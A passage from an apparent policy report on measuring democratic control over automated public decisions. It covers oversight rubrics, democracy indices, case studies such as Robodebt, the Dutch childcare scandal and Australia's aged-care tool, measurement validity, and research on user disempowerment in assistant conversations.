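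Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, grades whole arrangements for overseeing AI. He compares six of them, including American courts' use of risk scores in sentencing, the EU's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. He rates each on six requirements that he takes from political theory:

- **Legitimacy.** The people bound by a decision could reasonably accept the reasons for it.
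- **Accountability.** Bovens's three conditions of information, debate and consequences are in place.
- **Corrigibility.** Outsiders can correct or stop the AI system.
- **Non-domination.** The people affected can effectively contest decisions.
- **Subsidiarity.** Authority lies at the level where it works best, with room for local self-government.
- **Resilience.** The arrangement can survive the failure of one of its parts.

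A "strong" rating means working institutions meet the requirement, and "adequate" means they meet it with minor gaps. "Strained" means there are weaknesses that only reform can fix, and "failing" means nothing meets the core of the requirement. Of the 36 ratings, four are strong, 13 adequate, 14 strained and five failing. Four of the five failing ratings are for the companies' voluntary commitments.

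Sentencing is the arrangement closest to an ordinary government decision. Rost rates its corrigibility as adequate, partly because Wisconsin's Supreme Court barred judges from letting a commercial risk score called COMPAS determine a sentence. He rates its accountability as strained because the company's trade secrets keep defendants and courts from seeing how the score works. These ratings describe what the institutions allow, so they would be the same whether judges followed the score in every case or in fewer than half, as the Virginia judges described earlier did.

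The AI Act has the same six ratings as sentencing but for different reasons, so the written explanation behind each rating is more useful than the rating itself. The Act's accountability is strained because most suppliers of high-risk systems assess their own products and many member states were late in appointing regulators. Forcing a company to disclose its method might solve much of the problem in sentencing, but it would not give a member state the regulator it lacks.

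Rost does not average the ratings, which is sensible because he treats every requirement as necessary. If "failing" counted as 0 and "strong" as 3, the British government's AI Security Institute would average about 1.2, slightly better than "strained", even though he rates it as failing on corrigibility because it cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Averaging would also mean assuming that the step from "failing" to "strained" is as large as the step from "adequate" to "strong", and nobody knows whether it is.

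He designed the framework and made all the ratings himself, and he offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. Another analyst might well rate the borderline cases differently.

### Asking experts how democratic a country is

Large democracy projects use many raters. The biggest academic one, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), asks experts on each country questions such as whether the legislature routinely questions officials. Usually at least five experts answer each question independently. Some may be stricter than others, so some experts also rate other countries, which allows their standards to be compared. If an expert gives a parliament 2 out of 4 where colleagues give it 3, and is just as severe about every other country they rate, the lower score probably reflects a stricter standard rather than a different view of that parliament. V-Dem uses a statistical model to adjust the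 ratings for such patterns and estimate how uncertain each result is.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, builds its democracy indices entirely from data collected by others. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (Skaaning and Hudson, 2026) explains how the indices combine 155 indicators from 23 data sets, with V-Dem as the largest source. They cover 174 countries from 1975 to 2025. Each country gets separate scores for representation, rights, the rule of law and participation, but no overall democracy score. It also gets scores for narrower aspects of these categories, such as credible elections and an effective parliament.

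How an index should combine its indicators depends on how they relate to the concept being measured. Infant mortality and life expectancy both reflect a country's basic welfare, so they usually move together, and dropping one would not change the measure's meaning much. Statisticians call such a measure *reflective*. A measure is *formative* when its indicators are parts of the concept. Representative government, for example, consists of both contested elections and a wide right to vote, and a measure that dropped either would measure something else. International IDEA multiplies these two parts, so a country with 0.9 for contested elections and 0.5 for the right to vote gets 0.45, rather than the 0.7 an average would give. Similarly, a parliament's knowledge of an agency's software and its power to change it are both parts of control, so an index builder should be cautious about averaging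 them.

None of International IDEA's 155 indicators appears to deal with automated decisions. International IDEA uses only some of V-Dem's hundreds of indicators, so V-Dem may still have one that does. The closest item comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. Its analysts judge whether the elected head of government and legislators determine the government's policies. They could in principle give a lower rating to a country whose ministers had lost control of their software, but they would first have to know about it, and often even parliaments do not know.

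Other indicators could miss the problem altogether. In the invented country where a contractor keeps the benefit formula secret, members of parliament might question the minister about it every week and learn nothing from the replies. V-Dem's experts could still truthfully answer that the legislature routinely questions officials.

International IDEA would find it difficult to add an indicator for automated decisions. Skaaning and Hudson look for data that cover at least 130 countries, come from a credible and transparent process, and are updated regularly. Sweden's count of automated decisions covers only one country and one year, and national algorithm registers use different criteria for what to include. So these indices probably omit automation more because suitable data are lacking than because it is unimportant to democracy. Expert surveys could fill the gap faster than official statistics.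 But an expert who follows national politics closely may not know what a benefits agency's software does, and five experts who all guess from the same newspaper reports could agree and still be wrong.

Small changes would also be hard to detect. International IDEA publishes a range around most scores, and the true value should fall within that range about 68 per cent of the time. If a country's score for an effective parliament fell from 0.62 to 0.58, with a margin of 0.03 either way, the two ranges would overlap and the change would not be statistically significant. A gradual handover of decisions to automated systems might produce many small falls before anyone could be sure of a trend.

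### One score, several scores or a threshold

A single score is easy to report in a headline and can change what governments pay attention to. Kim and colleagues point to the Human Development Index, which helped widen economic debate beyond income and growth. But a single score leaves out detail. In the example of Countries A and B, separate scores would show that Country A's parliament is well informed but almost powerless, and would remove the need to choose between the arithmetic and the geometric mean.

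With separate scores, however, readers must decide which aspects matter most, and a government can quote the flattering scores and omit the rest. International IDEA tries to make its scores easier to read by calling anything above 0.7 high and anything below 0.4 low. Skaaning and Hudson advise caution with these labels, because countries scoring 0.69 and 0.71 may be very similar.

The Tyranny Tracker, launched in 2026 by the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, assigns no scores. Its researchers instead sort 179 countries and territories into democracies, hybrid authoritarian regimes and fully authoritarian regimes (El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio, 2026, *Tracking Tyranny in an Age of Democratic Backsliding*). They document what each government has done to elections, dissent and institutional checks, then judge whether it has crossed a qualitative threshold. They give particular weight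 to whether courts can still rule against the executive, so that the outcome of an important case is uncertain.

This approach can reveal a weakness that an average would hide. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which publishes a scored democracy index, has classified Singapore as a "flawed democracy", but El-Hage and colleagues call it a hybrid authoritarian regime. They accept that its courts may be efficient but find that judges rarely, if ever, rule against the government in politically sensitive cases, and that the opposition has little chance of winning an election. Efficient courts and administration could partly offset these weaknesses in an average score.

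Researchers still have to choose a threshold, however. If they required at least 40 on both measures of control over software, Country B would pass and Country A would fail. If they required 50, both would fail. Experts may also disagree about where to set a qualitative threshold, and outsiders can't rerun a judgement as easily as a calculation.

The Tyranny Tracker would probably miss automation for another reason. El-Hage and colleagues focus on systematic abuse of executive power rather than isolated or technocratic policy changes, and a decision to let software assess benefit claims normally looks technocratic. Dozens of such decisions could leave parliament with little say over welfare policy while elections stayed fair and the courts remained independent.

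### Indices that may reward automation

Governments are often more interested in rankings of how digital they are. According to Guerrero-Sierra and colleagues, the readiness index by the consultancy Oxford Insights assesses digital infrastructure, data availability and institutions' capacity to use AI in public services. A high score means that a government is well prepared to use AI. The score does not measure whether voters' representatives can control the results, and a government can raise it by preparing to automate decisions.

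| Index or scale | What a high score means | Does it locate a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| CORDA | Low exposure to AI-amplified backsliding | No |
| AI Power Disparity Index (no data yet) | One group has much power over another | No |
| Algorithmic Alignment Index | Closeness to the EU, US or Chinese model | No |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | AI policies and practices fit democratic values | No |
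| Democracy Levels | A democratic process holds more of the power | Yes, one kind of decision at a time |
| Rost's rubric | An oversight arrangement meets a requirement | Partly, through who can correct the system |
| International IDEA's indices | One aspect of democracy works well | Only broadly, through who determines policy |
| Readiness indices | The government is well prepared to use AI | No |

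If the invented benefits agency also let software decide the claims that caseworkers now sign, the country might well climb in a readiness index, and the minister could present this as success. The country would not necessarily lose points for the contractor's secret formula. Some broader indices include safeguards. Stanford University's tool for comparing countries has eight pillars, which include responsible AI and policy but also research, the economy and infrastructure. A reader would need the separate pillar scores to see whether strong research was making up for weak safeguards.

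Other indices also use some of these measures. Oxford Insights' readiness score is one of the three indicators of closeness to the United States in the Algorithmic Alignment Index, so a government that prepares to automate its services scores as closer to the United States even if its policies stay the same. International IDEA includes the United Nations' e-Participation Index, which Skaaning and Hudson describe as focused on infrastructure, among its six indicators of civil society. A government could therefore improve its civil society score by building a consultation website, even if no official read the replies. The effect is probably small, because the other five indicators rely on the judgement of experts and analysts who can see whether the government listens.

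## Appeals, audits and public inquiries

A country can score well on an index of democracy while one of its agencies demands money from thousands of people who owe nothing. Such mistakes usually emerge after the agency has sent its demands, when claimants appeal, auditors examine the files or members of parliament ask questions. Appeals, audits and inquiries are therefore evidence of whether anyone can correct an agency's decisions.

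### What appeals reveal

The *appeal rate* is the share of decisions that people challenge, and the *reversal rate* is the share of those challenges that succeed. *Time to correction* is how long one person waits for a remedy. *Time to a change of rule* is how long the agency takes to stop repeating the mistake in other people's cases.

Suppose the invented benefits agency refuses 20,000 claims in a year, 400 claimants appeal and 160 win. The appeal rate is 2 per cent and the reversal rate is 40 per cent. If the tribunal judged correctly, at least 160 refusals were wrong, or 0.8 per cent of the total. The 40 per cent rate does not apply to the 19,600 people who did not appeal, because claimants with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. To estimate the error rate in that group, an auditor could ask experienced caseworkers to re-examine 200 of its refusals, picked at random. If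 20 were wrong, roughly 1,960 people who did not appeal were wrongly refused.

A low appeal rate may mean that the agency decides well, but it could equally mean that claimants do not know they can challenge a decision or cannot tell what was wrong with it. Södertörn University's *More public-sector decisions are being made by AI* (2023) describes a study of public attitudes in Estonia, Sweden and Germany by Anne Kaun, Anders Olof Larsson and Anu Masso. They found that people were generally unaware of their rights over the data they contribute to automated decisions. This is only indirect evidence about appeals, but people who do not know how an agency may use their data are unlikely to object to its use.

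Estonians and Swedes were also more positive about automation than Germans. The researchers think this could reflect cultural differences and how much people trust the authorities. If people who trust the authorities appeal less, comparing appeal rates between Sweden and Germany might be a better measure of trust than of the quality of decisions.

An agency can correct individual cases quickly but be very slow to change the rule that caused the errors. If a faulty formula causes 50 wrong refusals a week and the agency takes two years to replace it, about 5,200 more people receive a wrong refusal, even if everyone who wins an appeal gets their money within a month.

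### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used its Robodebt scheme to find people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. When the welfare agency had no better information, its system spread the annual total evenly over the year and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had declared.

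The method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half. The average is A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The system would treat A$13,000 as undeclared income and calculate a debt for benefits the person was entitled to. A clerk could have made the same mistake, but not in as many cases. In an opinion article, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, put the total at 433,000 people and A$1.7 billion, or about A$3,900 each.

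The Department of Human Services formally raised the debts, and from 2016 it did so largely without an official checking the figures first. Ministers or senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time. In 2023, a Royal Commission (a public inquiry with strong legal powers) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that existing law did not allow this use of averages.

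From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that average income alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted each ruling without appealing, but kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, other claimants had little chance of learning about them. The claimants who won got legal accountability, but parliament learned very little from their cases.

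The government changed the rule only in November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. This was more than four years after the scheme began and over two and a half years after the first tribunal rulings against it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 a model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

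Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud in 2021. The government resigned over the scandal that year, but many of the accusations were much older. Blaming the system also leaves out the official policy that made an accusation so ruinous. The system influenced which families officials examined, but the policy determined how much they had to repay. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and the authority held that anyone who could not prove full payment had no right to any benefit for that year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for the last €200 of her own share might therefore have to repay all €10,000.

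Officials formally made the decisions. Ministers could have told them to apply the law more leniently, and Parliament could have changed it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, could have rejected the strict reading of the law but upheld it for years, so parents who appealed usually had little hope. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised how a group of these families had been treated. The court reversed its position in October 2019, after persistent work by journalists and a few members of parliament.

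In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed lawmakers and the administrative courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned the following month. The rule changed more than two years after the ombudsman's report, and compensation took much longer.

### A Swedish risk profile

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose whom to check for fraud. The system scored parents who claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child, and a high enough score automatically started an investigation. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* dates the system to 2013. In November 2024, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that it wrongly singled out women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. They also found that it was bad at identifying men and rich people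 who had cheated.

The agency replied that it followed Swedish law and that applicants would receive any benefit they were entitled to, whether or not the profile had selected them. Appeals could not reveal the problem, because a mother who is investigated and then gets her money has no refusal to appeal against, and a rich man who cheats undetected will not complain.

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including this one, and found that none had faced consequences from a complaint about ethnic discrimination in its decisions. People often cannot tell that a decision was discriminatory, and many decisions by government agencies fall outside the Discrimination Act. The auditors want agencies to look for the risk of discrimination themselves, but officials were unsure which methods data protection rules would allow.

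Computer Weekly reports that the British welfare department made such a check in February 2024 and found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in how a machine-learning system selected benefit claims for investigation. The public learned of this only because a legal charity obtained a document describing the check under freedom of information law.

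Managers at the Swedish agency could have switched off the profile at any time. The data protection regulator began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the profile during the inspection. The regulator closed the case that November because the risk had gone. The correction came about 12 years after the profile was introduced and within about a year of the press reports.

It is difficult to say who forced the agency to stop using the profile. The agency said it stopped to check whether the profile complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now had better data from employers. The regulator never ruled on whether the profile had been lawful. Another official body, the Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate, reported in 2018 that the profile's design did not meet the requirement of equal treatment, but the agency kept using it for about seven more years.

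### Aged care without an override

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for care that lets older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which became mandatory in November 2025. One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the applicant's priority. The assessor cannot change either result, even if it is clearly wrong.

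Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that the eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and that an error of one level can cost someone A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. Experts had estimated how much support people with particular answers would need, but there is no public evidence that anyone tested those estimates against the care people later needed.

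The algorithm follows fixed rules, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, so the dispute has little to do with machine learning. The government could have kept the same software and let assessors correct its results. Early guidance provided for this, but the department removed the function before launch, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department is formally responsible for the results, and it argues that a standard method shares out limited money consistently. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since two assessors may well disagree about the same person, but an algorithm can also repeat the same mistake consistently.

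People noticed quickly. Liao counts 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome of the review | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department kept the original decision | 92 |
| Department changed the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
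| Not explained | 65 |

The department reversed its decision in 22 per cent of all 606 finalised requests, or 59 per cent of the 224 in which it either kept or changed the decision. The higher figure is a better guide to how well challenged decisions stood up, but it leaves out the 215 requests that were withdrawn. The people who withdrew them may have got what they wanted informally, or they may have given up.

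Neither percentage is the tool's error rate. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, it would have completed nearly 120,000 in the new system's first seven months, so roughly one applicant in 120 asked for a review. Many of the others may have been satisfied, but Hindustan Times notes that applicants often do not know how the tool reached its result, which makes the result hard to challenge. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes. Providers have an interest in higher funding, and 150 examples cannot show how common the problem is.

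In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into automated aged care assessments, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). His report appeared on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had run the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was for plain explanations, a route to review and published rules, and the other was for a body to audit automated decisions.

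The department pointed to 22,000 live trials in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department "may still not" understand key parts of its own legal framework. He also criticised the department for using complaints too little to detect faults, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. His office did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many people received a wrong one, so it is still unclear how accurate the results are.

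The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) records that the Senate passed a bill on 2 July to let assessors override the tool. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how officials had used the tool, and would give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the governing Labor party voted against the bill and that the minister promised his own form of human oversight instead. The following month, parliament passed the disability insurance law described earlier, which extended automation in another care programme.

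In a later interim report, summarised in Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a Senate committee was still asking for a change in the law. The government plans to introduce a review route for exceptional cases in January 2027, 14 months after the tool became mandatory, and an independent review should report in the first half of that year. Pressure from the Ombudsman, senators and a steady flow of complaints has not yet forced the government to restore the human override.

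An override would solve only part of the problem. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. The algorithm determined her place in a queue that existed because of funding decisions and a shortage of care. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, rising prices and the way the programme charges its users.

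### Which indicator would have raised the alarm

Suppose each government had published five indicators from the first day and somebody had read them. This is a generous assumption, because Robodebt ended before any city had an algorithm register.

| Case | AI register | Automation rate | Coding of laws | Override rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No, it used no AI | Yes, when staff stopped checking | No, the law allowed computer decisions | No, few cases had a reviewer | Yes, from 2017 |
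| Dutch childcare benefits | Only if it listed nationality as a factor | No, officials decided | No | Unlikely | No, the court upheld the rule until 2019 |
| Swedish risk profile | Perhaps | No, it only selected cases | No | Only if split by group | No, there was little to appeal |
| Australian aged care | Perhaps not, it follows fixed rules | No, an assessor sees everyone | Yes, before launch | No, it is always zero | Yes, within months |

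The reversal rate performs best, giving a warning in two of the four cases. In Robodebt, the tribunal's rulings contained the warning years before the scheme ended, but a single reversal rate for all welfare appeals could easily have hidden it. The tribunal would have had to publish its reasons for each reversal for readers to see the same fault recurring. The Dutch case shows that a low reversal rate can be misleading. An appeal can correct an official who misapplies a rule, but if the highest court accepts a harsh rule, appeals will keep failing however much harm the rule does.

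The automation rate works least well as a measure in aged care. The rate is zero because an assessor meets every applicant, even though the algorithm alone decides the funding. The override rate is also zero because assessors have no way to override the algorithm, but someone who did not know the rules might mistake this for perfect agreement or automation bias.

A coder reading carefully could have spotted the missing override before the first assessment by asking whether a person must be able to intervene, but not by recording only explicit prohibitions. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, told the Senate that the ban on overriding was on page 37 of a user guide for assessors, and that the rule cited there does not mention overriding. He sits on the committee that examined the rules and said that nobody had told it about the ban. According to the Ombudsman, assessors cannot replace the results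 because the law does not give them the authority to do so.

Counting the laws that permit automated decisions would have given false reassurance about Robodebt, because Australian social security law already let computers make decisions. The scheme was illegal because it treated average income as proof of a debt. A coder would have noticed this only by comparing the calculation with the statute, as the government's own lawyers had done in 2014.

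A register might have helped most in Sweden, if the entry had listed the groups the profile selected most often. The agency would probably have objected, because it had refused to give details, saying they would help people avoid detection. But it could have published the share of investigations in each group that found nothing wrong and still kept secret how the profile worked.

These results come from looking back at four failures that had already been discovered. Governments rarely hold inquiries into systems that work, so the four cases don't show how many of the 112 automated processes in Sweden's agencies in 2019 were sound. They also don't show how often an indicator would have raised a false alarm. If a government runs 1,000 systems, of which ten are seriously harmful, an indicator might flag eight of those ten along with 198 of the other 990. Only about 4 per cent of its 206 alarms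 would be right, and checking them all would take about 17 years of auditors' work at a month per alarm.

An audit office could avoid this bias by choosing systems at random from a complete list, including those nobody has complained about, and re-examining a sample of decisions from each. If it checked 50 systems and found serious faults in three, it would estimate a failure rate of 6 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 17 per cent. That range is wide, but inquiries into known scandals cannot provide an estimate of the failure rate at all, however many are held.

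## Whether the indicators measure loss of democratic control

An audit office that finds serious faults in three of 50 systems still has to work out what those faults mean for democratic control. One system might use the wrong formula for irregular earnings, but if a parliamentary committee can find the error and have it corrected within a month, the agency has made a mistake that democratic control can repair. Voters have lost control over the formula if nobody in parliament can get it changed, even if it is correct.

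People who disagree about how to measure control often also disagree about what it means. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, call for a clear distinction between these two kinds of dispute. If one person thinks control means a human signature on every decision and another thinks it means that parliament can change the rule, they disagree about the concept, and statistics cannot settle that. Once they agree on a definition, evidence can show how well a measure fits it. Under the definition used so far, control exists if the voters' representatives can learn of an outcome, contest it and change it.

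### What the measures leave out

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers the whole of a concept and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of American healthcare models that used the cost of care as a sign of need, in order to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. But people with poor access to care cost less than others who are equally ill, and only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black. The automation rate has a similar weakness as a sign of lost democratic control. It is easy to obtain and somewhat related to loss of control, but it depends heavily on how many cases an agency handles and how simple they are.

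Most of the other measures also cover only part of the definition. The override rate and the share of AI text in official documents describe how people work. Registers help representatives learn which systems exist, and appeals show whether individuals can contest a decision. Only the time an agency takes to change a faulty rule comes close to measuring the last part of the definition, and it can reflect pressure from a court or a newspaper rather than from parliament.

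Measures of democracy have had the same problem. Several scholars defined democracy as including votes for all adults, then scored countries only on whether men could vote. Others defined it by its elections and so gave high scores to some Central and South American countries where the military still controlled parts of policy. Many scholars responded by adding the condition that the elected government must have real power to rule. A benefit formula that a contractor controls and no minister can change is a much smaller limit on that power, but of the same kind, so the makers of democracy indices could extend this condition to software without a new theory of democracy.

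### Whether the measures agree

Different measures of the same thing should broadly agree, which is called *convergent validity*, but these measures often don't. In one year, Sweden's agencies made 121 million fully automated decisions, none of them using AI. In Australian aged care, the automation rate was zero, although an algorithm alone set each person's funding. Such disagreements are good evidence that the figures measure different things, though they don't prove that any of the figures is wrong.

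Agreement between measures can also mislead, because they may share the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach discuss the COMPAS risk score, which treats an arrest as a sign of a crime. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, two democracy indices that draw on the same expert survey will tend to agree even if the survey misses something.

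A measure should also give different results from measures of other things (*discriminant validity*). Suppose researchers score 40 countries on loss of democratic control, and their ranking is almost identical to a ranking by the share of people who file taxes online. They have then probably measured how digital each government is.

These comparisons are of little use if a measure varies widely when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. A seeded-error test with very few planted errors is unstable in the same way.

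### Looking for a more direct test

*Criterion validity* is agreement with a more direct measure that people already trust. For example, survey researchers can check official voting records to see whether people who say they voted really did. There is no such record of democratic control. The scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Sweden are a partial substitute, but they include only problems that somebody eventually discovered.

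Agencies' compliance with amendments might be a better standard for testing the indicators. Suppose parliament orders changes to 40 benefit rules over several years. Researchers could record what share of decisions follow each new rule six months later, then check whether any indicator predicted the result. If agencies that automate 90 per cent of their decisions comply as quickly as those that automate 10 per cent, the automation rate is not a useful sign of lost control.

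This test would cover only the changes that parliament thought to ask for. Members who have never heard of a formula will not order anyone to change it, so researchers would need a second test of whether members can learn what they need to know. They could pick 20 decisions at random, ask the agency to explain them to a committee, and ask the members to work out what each decision would have been if the claimant had earned €200 more.

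### Two agencies and one score

Suppose two benefits agencies in different countries, North and South, each publish five indicators. North's software decides 90 per cent of claims using a formula set out in statute, and the agency's appeals process works well. In South, reviewers sign 95 per cent of decisions after software recommends an outcome, and they approve every recommendation. Each figure in the table is a percentage, and a higher one is supposed to mean more control.

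| Indicator | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that a person formally makes | 10 | 95 |
| Systems listed in the country's AI register | 20 | 100 |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 60 | 0 |
| Decisions under rules that parliament approved | 95 | 30 |
| Wrong refusals corrected within six months | 75 | 15 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **52** | **48** |
| **Average, first indicator counted twice** | **45** | **56** |

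North comes first if the five indicators count equally, and South comes first if the human share of decisions counts twice. Neither weighting is a mistake. Someone who believes a person should decide every claim has a good reason to count that share twice, while someone who cares mainly about correcting errors does not. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such differences over values openly, because those most affected are unlikely to find them in the mathematics.

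Under the definition used here, North keeps more democratic control than South. Its parliament approved the formula, and most people who are wrongly refused get their money. South's two high scores have little to do with control, since its reviewers change no decisions and it has only one system to register. North's low register score doesn't indicate a loss of control if its main systems are left out of the AI register because they use fixed rules, and parliament already knows about them.

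None of the five indicators measures whether North's parliament could change the formula next year. If the contractor needed three years to rewrite the code, parliament would have lost much of its power over a rule it had approved.

### When more AI means more control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who have AI write all their code are not necessarily disempowered, and many people would welcome the help. The objection also applies to government. If committee staff used AI to search an agency's 900 pages of decision rules for contradictions, a count of AI use would rise even though parliament had become better able to question the agency.

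The author thinks metrics of AI use need other evidence alongside them, and suggests several kinds besides testing reviewers with cases they should flag:

- **Interviews.** Social scientists could study people who use AI in a particular sector or for a particular task.
- **Formal measures of power.** These roughly describe how wide a range of outcomes someone can bring about. The author warns that a remote control for the universe would not empower anyone who didn't know what the buttons did. A minister with legal authority over every setting in a benefit system may be in much the same position.
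- **Prediction.** People have less power over a system if they cannot predict the important things it will do.
- **Self-report.** Researchers could ask people whether they feel disempowered.

Prediction is probably the easiest of these to turn into a number. Members of a committee could see 100 anonymised claims and guess which ones the software granted. If it granted 80, a member who always answered "granted" would get 80 right, so the score has to allow for that:

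*prediction score = (share correct − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80)*

A member who got 90 right would score 0.5, on a scale where 0 means knowing nothing about individual claims and 1 means predicting every one correctly. A high score would show that members understand the system, but not that they can change it.

Self-reports are the weakest evidence for this purpose. A reviewer who catches none of the planted errors may still feel in charge, and an adviser can't report that the chatbot left out an option if they don't know the option exists.

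The kind of access people have also matters. In a reply to the essay, one reader compared a piano with software for editing sound waves directly. The software can produce any sound, but it does not empower people to compose as a piano does. An agency that publishes its source code gives parliament something like the sound-editing software. A tool that let members change the income limit and see which households would gain or lose would be closer to the piano, but a register might record both as "transparent".

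In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk makes the stronger claim that technical disclosure gives far more power to AI experts from private companies than to ordinary citizens or officials. The public then depends on unaccountable intermediaries, who can either explain or obscure how a model works. She also doubts explanations that tell people only what they would have to change to get a different decision. For example, a child-protection system might tell parents that moving house would help them keep their child. The parents would know what to do but could not question the reasoning, and the state would have more power over how they lived. If the indicator were the number of explanations sent, this would count as progress. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system instead, including who benefits and who bears the burdens, by standards that people have decided politically.

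### What conversations with an assistant can show

The largest body of data on disempowerment concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Anthropic, the maker of the AI assistant Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values.

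A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these things to happen. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's. This standard is fairly lenient, since a "moderate" rating for a severe case would count as a match.

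Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer still. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development. The researchers also found signs that some users had acted on false beliefs or regretted messages the assistant had written for them. In conversations with user feedback, the rate appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but a change in who gave feedback could explain it.

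These rates do not show how much influence people have over institutions, partly because of how situational disempowerment is defined. A claimant who knows that her refusal is wrong, and writes an honest objection in her own words, is not situationally disempowered even if the agency throws her letter away. Sharma and colleagues distinguish their subject from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which they regard as more structural, pervasive and permanent. They suggest that the two could be linked if teams of people and AI replace people working alone and the teams' work gradually departs from human values, but they did not test this.

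Adding up individual conversations also gives each the wrong weight. In one of the researchers' examples, a person asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the draft does not reflect their view. Suppose 5,000 people comment on such a plan. If an assistant seriously misrepresented five of them, the planners would hardly notice. If it nudged 4,000 of them slightly in the same direction, each conversation might be rated only "mild", but the planners would get a false picture of public opinion. To find such an effect, researchers would have to compare what people thought beforehand with what they submitted, and then follow the comments through to the decision.

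### Compared with what?

Even perfect data on today's agencies would not show whether democratic control has fallen, because that also depends on how much there was before. People who study automation disagree about that earlier level, and both sides have good arguments.

According to *Legitimacy and automated decisions* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher makes one of the best-known cases for concern. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how far people can take part in those decisions or understand them. Keeping a person involved may not help if the algorithm relies on factors too complex for anyone to interpret, because that person will have little basis for disagreeing with it.

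Danaher adapts an argument by David Estlund, another philosopher. If a decision procedure is legitimate only because it produces good outcomes, and some people are better than others at reaching them, then those people should have most of the authority. The same reasoning would favour giving authority to any algorithm that got better results. Danaher resists this conclusion because he thinks legitimacy also depends on the procedure itself, including whether those affected can follow it and contribute. He accepts that people may have to trade good outcomes against these qualities of the procedure.

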